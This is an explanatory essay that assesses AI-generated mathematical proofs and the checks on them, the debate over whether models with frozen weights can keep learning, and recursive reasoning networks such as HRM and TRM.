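The problem does have to be open, though. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that GPT-5 had found the solutions in ten existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

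### What needs checking

We need to know whether the problem had already been solved, whether the model's proof is correct, how much people helped, and how often the model failed on other problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often leave out the cost and the human guidance.

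Mathematicians increasingly check proofs by writing them in Lean, a programming language whose software rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. This makes Lean a nearly perfect checker, but someone still has to confirm that the statement being proved matches the original problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out.

Writing a proof in Lean can also take a great deal of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

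### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026 to test models on open problems under fixed conditions. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. He included only those whose solution would earn a human a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation, 72 hours and no human help. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

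A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but this cost $405, so it didn't count. (Epoch AI's software had underestimated Astra's prices and let it overspend.)

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five conjectures:

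| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together, including the failures, cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts alone cost much less. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none of them.

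Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 works, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

In a preliminary count, Adamczewski and Bloom found three different arguments among Astra's four proofs for problem 126. A model that was imperfectly recalling one proof would probably have produced the same argument each time.

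The scores also show how much harder open problems are than difficult problems with known answers. Epoch AI describes its older FrontierMath Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the set of problems between those dates. Astra achieved the 97.6% score but got 3% on the Erdős conjectures. Part of the gap must come from the budget and from having to write the proofs in Lean.

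The 3% figure soon became outdated as a guide to what AI can do. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Two proofs about networks

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, says that any network of points and lines, such as a road map, has a collection of round trips that together use every line exactly twice, provided the network has no bridge. A bridge is a line whose removal would cut off part of the network. The conjecture is easy to prove for a flat map where roads meet only at junctions. Every road has an area of land on each side, so the trips around the edges of all the areas, including the outer edge, use each road twice. It is hard to prove for networks that can't be drawn flat without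 lines crossing.

OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* claims to prove every case of the conjecture. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced the proof in just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel. The company also published the prompt, which defines the terms and asks for a complete resolution. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, all it took was telling the model not to give up. The prompt is helpful, but it doesn't show how many other conjectures OpenAI tried without success.

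The Decoder reports that Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. The commentator Adam Spencer says the proof is two pages long and uses only techniques known since the 1980s. If he is right, the missing citations matter a great deal, because they would show which steps somebody had already taken.

Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows more clearly how such an argument can work. A tree is a connected network with no closed loops. The conjecture says that if the points of a network have more than k − 2 connections each on average, the network contains every tree with k points. For trees with five points, the average has to exceed three. This threshold can't be lowered, because a network made of separate groups of four points, with each point connected to the other three in its group, averages exactly three connections per point and contains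 no tree with five points.

Adamczewski and Bloom summarise the proof. Suppose a network has n points and m lines. List the points in some order and count the connections of the first one. Do this for every possible order and add up the results. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and the connections of all the points add up to 2m, because every line has two ends. So the total is:

2m(n − 1)!

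An argument by induction then shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, the total can be at most:

(k − 2)n!

Dividing both by n! shows that the average number of connections, 2m/n, is at most k − 2. A network with a higher average therefore contains all of the trees.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same thing in two ways, which is a standard method that students learn, but for over 60 years nobody had thought of counting this particular thing.

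### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean. An OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars.

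OpenAI's agents relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. Their method needed an irregular outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame this obstacle. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, says Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

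It is less clear what else the agents had to work with. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on closely related problems, using several companies' models. OpenAI says rumours of their success inspired its own attempt. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from Buckmaster, in which he says OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on the pair's data. If it had, the agents would have started from much more than the published literature.

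In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. So the result is probably right, but the Lean code isn't evidence for the paper's argument. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

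On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted an AI-assisted paper making the stronger claim that a singularity can form with no outside force. As of 25 November, they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group settles one problem, the claimed success rate is at least 9%. Knowing how many problems the model was given partly addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures, though OpenAI didn't publish the prompts.

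OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hardly anyone could have read many of the manuscripts in a day, so the low withdrawal rate may not reflect how many contain errors.

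Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't yet released.

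At the start of December 2026, the evidence for these claims was as follows:

| Claim | Lean check | Check by outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes, after the announcement | Yes, and they wrote a companion paper |
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | Yes, against statements fixed in advance | Bloom has written informal explanations |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | Yes, but not of the argument in the paper | Hansen thinks the Lean code is a solution |
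| Yang–Mills existence | Yes | Five physicists checked that the code matches the problem |
| The 722 manuscripts | Many, but not all | No general endorsement; most still need independent review |

For any of the 722 that lack both a Lean proof and an expert's approval, OpenAI itself warns that there could be errors.

### Old methods or new ideas

Bloom used to object to using Erdős problems to measure AI, because many that AI solved were obscure and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the unit distance result the first produced autonomously by an AI "that I find exciting in itself". The proof used ideas from a distant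 branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result.

Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, is more reserved about that proof. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He still calls the proof a very important milestone. But he guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem is a long way off, because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

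This fits most of the cases. The models are very good at extending existing research programmes and at combining tools that people had kept apart. That is original work by the usual standards of mathematics, and Adamczewski and Bloom say open problems are often solved this way. There is much less evidence that models invent concepts that mathematicians then build on, though it may be too early to tell, since experts haven't yet digested the proofs. Bloom thinks the proof of problem 571 is the hardest of Astra's five, and says it will take time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

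In every case here, people supplied the problem. Litt says that in his own research, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Models do some of this discovery inside a proof, as Astra did when it found the right thing to count. Alpöge says that when he worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, he chose the approach, after which Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps.

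### Sutton's reply and the training claim

Sutton's answer to such results predates most of them. When Patel raised the mathematics olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, because it means working out the consequences of given assumptions.

He is right that the two differ. A model that works in Lean has all the rules from the start and doesn't need to discover any by experiment. Even the Navier–Stokes result is about idealised equations rather than real water. None of these proofs shows whether a model could operate an unfamiliar machine and learn from that how it behaves.

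But working out consequences is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, which makes the reply a large concession. The results show that a model which starts from human text can reason beyond what people have already worked out. The chess networks that outplayed their training data may only have removed other players' errors, but there was no existing proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture for a model to correct.

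These proofs are consistent with the weak training claim, because the named models that produced them were trained on outcomes after text prediction. Those models also used a great deal of test-time computation, and nobody has shown that a base model could produce such proofs. The proofs show that human text gives a reasoner something to start from, but Sutton can still argue that a system without it would eventually do better.

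## Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning

Proving the Erdős–Sós conjecture did not change GPT-6 Astra's weights. For Astra to build on the proof in a new session, someone has to supply the proof, and Astra has to read it as it would anyone else's work. Supporters of the learning claim think a system like this can't be generally intelligent, however much knowledge it has at release.

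### Storing facts and acquiring concepts

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each lab's way of preparing slides. He argues that employers value people because they can learn this kind of task from experience and a few corrections.

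Patel also infers from AI companies' spending that models are not about to learn on the job. If they were, there would be little point in training them beforehand to use Excel. He grants that teaching common tools once is efficient, but says most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

Written notes solve part of the problem. A program can save a user's preferences in a file and look them up months later without changing any weights. Byrnes calls this keeping track of information. He uses "real" continual learning to mean acquiring new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database of a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser or a pulse was. He would need years of study before the database was any use to him.

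### Copying a learner

Byrnes set out his main argument in March 2026 using a thought experiment. A network with random initial weights learns to play the video game Breakout by estimating how much reward each move will bring and adjusting its weights when the estimates are wrong. Over a million updates, it becomes an expert. A transformer is trained on the whole history of the network's play to predict the next move, as an LLM is trained to predict the next token. The transformer's weights are then frozen.

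The transformer may play about as well as the network it watched. But the original network could discover new strategies if it kept training, and Byrnes doesn't think the transformer could do the same. The original improves by changing its weights, whereas the transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers that its layers compute from the context.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal predictor, would avoid this problem, given unlimited computing power. It considers every possible computer program, favours the shorter ones, and keeps those that fit the data. One of those programs is the learning algorithm itself, so with enough data the predictor would find it and run it. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation its layers can compute, and Byrnes sees no reason why this should include a second, quite different learning algorithm that runs for millions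 of steps. He says the only practical way to know where those steps lead is to carry them out, with weights that change.

Byrnes thinks outcome training can't teach a frozen network to learn in this way either, and he says that letting the transformer write a long chain of thought makes no difference. But he doesn't rule out that LLMs could scale to superintelligence.

In principle, writing out steps makes a big difference, because a transformer that writes enough of them can simulate any ordinary algorithm, including a learning algorithm. In practice, a rough calculation supports Byrnes's argument. If the Breakout network has a million weights and most of them change at each of a million updates, a model that wrote out every change would need about a trillion numbers, ten million times the number of tokens in a 100,000-token chain.

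A model with fixed weights could get better at Breakout without copying the learner weight by weight. It could keep notes on which strategies worked, or write a program that plays the game. Byrnes has a good argument against exact copying, but showing that the model can't keep learning also requires ruling out these other ways of improving.

### Experiments on learning in context

In-context learning means that a model gets better at something from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform the same calculation as one step of gradient descent, so a network can do some learning in its activations. But if each layer performs about one step, a model with 60 layers gets about 60 steps per forward pass, and the Breakout network took a million steps. Byrnes accepts the result, and thinks LLMs may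 be able to match what people learn in a minute, though not what they learn in years.

Laskin and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much like the one Byrnes imagines and called the method Algorithm Distillation. They recorded reinforcement learning programs as they improved at simple tasks, then trained a transformer to predict the programs' actions. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better over repeated attempts at new tasks of the same kind. In one task, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room.

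Byrnes is skeptical of this. A transformer that had learned to search the room and then return to where it found a reward would improve in every new room, but it wouldn't have learned how to learn anything else. He proposes that researchers stop the recordings well before the original program reaches its best performance and see whether the transformer goes on to do better than anything in them.

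One of his readers thought a later paper had already shown this, but conceded that the chart in question didn't. Another reported training a small recurrent network on 50-step recordings of a program that chooses among slot machines. The network kept learning until step 100, 50 steps past the end of its examples. However, the program needs only a running tally for each machine, which is far easier to store in activations than the weights of a game-playing network.

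### A textbook in the context

Byrnes's linear algebra test puts an LLM in the same position, because it has to learn the subject only from textbooks in its context. Byrnes expects the model to fail because most sentences in such a textbook connect one unfamiliar concept with another. For example, a book may say that a row operation on a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, has the same effect as multiplying by an elementary matrix. A student who reads this on her first day gets nothing from it. After a few weeks of study her brain has changed, and she understands both the sentence and her own notes. The LLM's weights don't change as it reads, so it can't follow its own notes any better than the textbook.

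Critics reply that the model keeps the activations from earlier positions and later passes can read them, so it doesn't start from nothing at each token. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, the activations stored at the end of that explanation could represent the concept. Later passes could then use those activations much as they would use changed weights.

Byrnes answers that stored activations don't help enough, because information can't move from a higher layer at one position to a lower layer at a later one. Some ideas also have to be learned in order. For example, nobody can understand eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, without first understanding matrix multiplication. If the weights contain none of these ideas, he argues, the model must work through all of them in each pass, within a fixed number of layers.

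The critics point out that written tokens do carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. Byrnes replies that the textbooks already contain experts' explanations for beginners. He doesn't believe any text could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

Neither side has proved its case. Byrnes hasn't shown how many layers it takes to absorb an idea. If understanding eigenvectors depends on ten earlier ideas, a model with 60 layers has enough if each idea takes five layers, but not if each takes 20. He also assumes that every forward pass has to grasp the whole subject, when it only has to produce one useful token. For example, a model can multiply two matrices by looking up the rule and doing one small multiplication at a time. Byrnes would call this following instructions without understanding them. That objection is fair for questions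 that need a new idea, but a new idea might also come from many small steps.

The critics haven't shown that any model can write explanations that make a new subject usable. One of them agrees that current models would fail the test, and suspects that text prediction alone might never teach this skill. Outcome training might teach it by rewarding a model for writing explanations that suit it and for noticing when one hasn't worked. The same critic thinks LLMs could automate AI research without learning new subjects this deeply, because people have already developed most of the concepts that research needs.

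Byrnes also cites mathematicians who said that LLMs hadn't come up with useful new concepts. This evidence has weakened a little since March. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan regards the AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as real conceptual progress. He says the model introduced some small new abstractions on the way to the answer, although it still combined ideas from the existing literature. If he is right, a model can form modest new concepts and use them within a single task.

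### Models trained only on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so doing this can't replace Byrnes's experiment. The closest evidence comes from models trained from scratch on text from before a certain date.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text predates digital computers, so the researchers gave their models trained on old text a few short Python programs as examples and asked them to write new ones. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem.

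The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code. They improved slowly as they got larger and trained for longer. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that moves each letter back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies an example with small random changes could also produce the same answer within 100 attempts.

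So far this fits Byrnes's prediction, but it isn't a strong test. The models saw a handful of programs and no textbook, were small by current standards, and were trained on text full of scanning errors. In a separate comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A larger model that had learned to reason through outcome training might do much better.

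A fairer test would take two copies of a model trained only on old text, give one a Python textbook in its context, and continue training the other on the same textbook. If only the second copy could then write programs unlike any in the book, Byrnes would have good evidence that the weights need to change. If both failed, the model was probably too weak for the test to be informative.

Other researchers have tried the harder task of making a model rediscover a theory instead of learning it from a book. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, the model once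 suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and often just imitated the style of old physics texts.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that such failures should be expected. He thinks an LLM could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but couldn't come up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from. But he blames a lack of grounding in physical experience and proposes world models as the remedy. A model's failure to rediscover general relativity, which most physicists in 1911 didn't find either, therefore doesn't show whether the problem is frozen weights, learning from text, or the model's size.

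Later knowledge also leaks into these models through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The 1930 model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to test whether models have knowledge from after their cutoff dates. It warns that even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a later source, which makes a model's successes less convincing, though leaks can't explain its failures.

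### Updating weights after release

Some companies already change a model's weights while people are using it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, gives the coding company Cursor as an example. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then makes one update from the whole batch. He counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient. Someone who wants to teach the model one specific thing has to compete with 100,000 other users, and everyone gets the same weights.

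Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to read a single document and immediately produce a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for the LLM. This avoids the usual slow training. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning. Some of his readers think much larger adapters might qualify, if they had room for new skills and the system could keep building on them. But if the second network's own weights stay fixed, it must already be able to turn an unfamiliar subject into useful weights, which is close to the problem Byrnes raised.

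Learning could also happen across a population of models. A reader of Patel's essay suggests that thousands of copies of an LLM could do different jobs, record which skills they lacked, build practice tasks and train the next version. The group would keep learning even though each copy's weights stayed fixed. It might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn faster, because so many copies would be collecting it. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times.

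Patel predicted at the end of 2025 that some company would release a feature called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

### Sutton and Javed's remedy for forgetting

Sutton and Javed argue that weights have to keep changing because the world is far more complex than any system that tries to learn about it. They call this the big world hypothesis. A model can only approximate the world, so it should keep adjusting to the part it is dealing with. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet.

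This is a good argument that a model can't learn everything before its release. It doesn't show that all later learning has to go into the weights, and Javed accepts that some of it can stay in the context. He also doesn't object to training on text first, as long as learning doesn't stop there. The claim that a model must keep learning is therefore easier to defend than Sutton's view that training shouldn't start with human text.

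The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knows. Take a tiny model that predicts how long a delivery takes. It has one weight for the basic time, which it has correctly set at one hour, and another for the extra time when it rains, which is still zero. On the first rainy day, the delivery takes three hours. The model was wrong by two hours, and ordinary training would divide the correction between the two weights:

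| | Basic time | Extra time for rain | Prediction, rainy day | Prediction, dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal step sizes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the rain weight moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With equal step sizes, the model predicts the rainy-day delivery time correctly but no longer predicts dry-weather times correctly. Changing only the rain weight corrects the rainy-day prediction without affecting the dry-weather ones.

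Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", and the first part of his cure works like the last row of the table. The network learns a separate step size for each weight as it trains. Most step sizes become tiny, so a new example changes only a few weights. The second part is to keep adding new units with random weights and see which prove useful, as an algorithm called continual backprop does. Ordinary training starts with random weights but never adds more, and Sutton says the initial variety eventually gets used up.

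Dohare and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, trained networks on long series of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Networks trained with continual backprop, which keeps resetting a few little-used units, went on learning.

These experiments support only the second part of the cure. Dohare and colleagues studied networks that could no longer learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with an LLM. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton says he hopes to combine the two parts in the next couple of years, so "totally curable" is a forecast. Javed adds that nobody could simply apply the method to an existing LLM, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything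 else, so he would train a new foundation model from scratch.

### Whether this would be a new architecture

An LLM that kept training after its release would have the same layers as before, and information would flow through them in the same way, so Cursor's updates aren't a new architecture. Sutton and Javed's method changes the rule for adjusting weights and sometimes replaces a unit, but it could leave the transformer's overall design unchanged. Doc-to-LoRA could more reasonably be called a new architecture, because it adds a second network and a new route from the text to the weights.

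Activations can also, in principle, act as weights. A recurrent network carries a memory in its activations from one step to the next, and if that memory held a billion numbers, the network could use them as the weights of another learner. Byrnes accepts this but doesn't believe training would ever produce such a network, or that one would run efficiently.

Javed's own description of the problem supports the learning claim but not the architecture claim. When the interviewer asked whether the obstacle to continual learning was the algorithm or the practicalities of running such a system, he said it was "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

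## Networks that repeat computation internally before answering

A chain of thought lets a transformer take more steps in sequence, but each written token carries only about 17 bits back to the bottom layer. Some researchers build networks that send their full hidden state, the list of thousands of numbers that holds their internal result, through the same layers again without writing a token. If these networks reasoned much better than ordinary transformers with the same amount of computation, the architecture claim would gain some support.

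### The same layers, used many times

All these designs repeat one update:

h_(i+1) = f(h_i, x)

Here x is the question, h_i is the hidden state after i passes, and f is the set of layers, whose weights don't change between passes. An old method for finding the square root of a number x has the same form. It starts with h = 1 and keeps replacing h with the average of h and x/h. For x = 2, this gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414.

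The method also needs a stopping rule, such as ending when a pass changes h by less than 0.01. With that rule, it takes three passes for the square root of 2 and ten for the square root of 10,000, so the harder question gets more passes.

A network can also learn when to stop. After each pass, a small extra component gives the probability of stopping then, assuming the network hasn't already stopped. If it gives 10%, 50% and 60% after the first three passes, the cumulative probability of having stopped is 10%, 55% and 82%. A program set to stop when the cumulative probability passes 50% would answer after the second pass.

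Running 60 layers four times gives 240 sequential steps but needs memory for only 60 layers of weights. Repeating the layers doesn't save computation, because every pass takes as much as the first. The theoretical limit on what a fixed number of layers can compute still applies unless the number of passes can grow with the problem.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The idea dates to at least the Universal Transformer of 2018, but it drew wide attention in June 2025, when the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls chain of thought "a crutch" and proposes reasoning inside the hidden state instead.

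HRM has two modules, which work at different speeds:

- fast state ← f_L(fast state, slow state, x), at every step
- slow state ← f_H(slow state, fast state), once every few steps

Networks that repeat a computation tend to settle into a state that hardly changes, so extra passes add little. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) counters this by pairing a fast module with a slow one. Each change in the slow module's state gives the fast module a new input to process. This two-speed design is modelled on brain regions that operate at different speeds.

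Training starts from random weights and about 1,000 puzzles with their solutions. After each forward pass, the training program compares the proposed solution with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next pass starts from the hidden state the last one reached, so it revises the previous solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculates in *Less is More* that, with up to 16 passes, a puzzle can go through the equivalent of 384 layers.

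HRM has only 27 million weights. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, it solved 55% of a set of very hard ones. It also solved 74.5% of a set of large mazes and 40.3% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes and 21% of the ARC tasks. Wang and colleagues also claim "nearly perfect" performance on Sudoku, but for that result they trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

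### What produced the ARC score

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

HRM's hierarchy hardly affected its score. An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted for the two modules with everything else unchanged, came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which might explain the remaining gap.

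Letting HRM revise its answer once raised its ARC score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score. But most of the benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts per puzzle gained more than 15 points even when it had only one attempt in the test, and extra test attempts added much less. HRM's ARC score therefore doesn't come mainly from spending longer on hard puzzles during the test. Wang and colleagues themselves found that extra attempts helped with Sudoku but did little for ARC, where a solution usually takes only a few transformations.

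HRM also depended on training with the example grids from the same puzzles it would be tested on. Trained on those examples alone, without the other 560 puzzles in its usual data, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% in the original setup. This is allowed, and many competition systems do something similar. But when HRM answers, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that code, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training data.

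### A smaller network that does better

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, dropped the hierarchy and the comparison with brains. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with two layers. It keeps the question x, a current answer y and a working state z, and repeats two operations:

- z ← f(x, y, z), six times
- y ← f(y, z), once

The working state acts like a chain of thought, and it has more room when the answer is kept separate. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the working state and the answer, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 71.9%.

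| Model | Weights | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5 or 19 million | 87.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

TRM's largest single improvement came from a change in training. To save memory, HRM's training adjusts the weights using only the last step of each module. This shortcut is sound if the hidden state has stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it usually hadn't. Tracing the error back through a full cycle of steps raised TRM's Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

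TRM did worse with four layers and fewer repetitions than with two layers and more repetitions. Jolicoeur-Martineau says she has no theory of why repetition beats a larger network, but she suspects that larger networks overfit, memorising the few training examples instead of learning the rule. If she is right, part of the advantage comes from having fewer weights, not from taking more steps. An LLM trained on trillions of tokens overfits much less, so it might gain much less from repetition.

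Some of TRM's ARC score comes from voting rather than from the network's design. The model attempts up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colours, and submits the most common answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of TRM's accuracy to this voting.

When TRM came out, it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both ARC tests with only 7 million weights. But neither HRM nor TRM is a general system. Each puzzle type needs its own training run, and the version of TRM that is best at Sudoku can't solve any mazes. Both networks also learn by matching correct recorded solutions, so their success isn't evidence for outcome training.

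### Lowering a learned score

Settling into a stable state doesn't guarantee a correct answer. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM has several stable states for a puzzle, some of which give wrong answers, and it usually stays in the first one it reaches.

Energy-based models add a score, called the energy, which is low when an answer fits the question and high when it doesn't. Suppose we want two numbers, a and b, whose sum is 10 and whose difference is 2. A suitable energy is:

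E = (a + b − 10)² + (a − b − 2)²

If both numbers start at 0, the energy is 104. The slope of E shows which way to change each number, and repeatedly taking a step downhill of an eighth of the slope gives:

| Step | a | b | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 26 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The numbers approach the solution, 6 and 4. Every step revises the whole answer, and the program can stop when the slope is almost flat. As before, the program applies f repeatedly, but f is now a step downhill.

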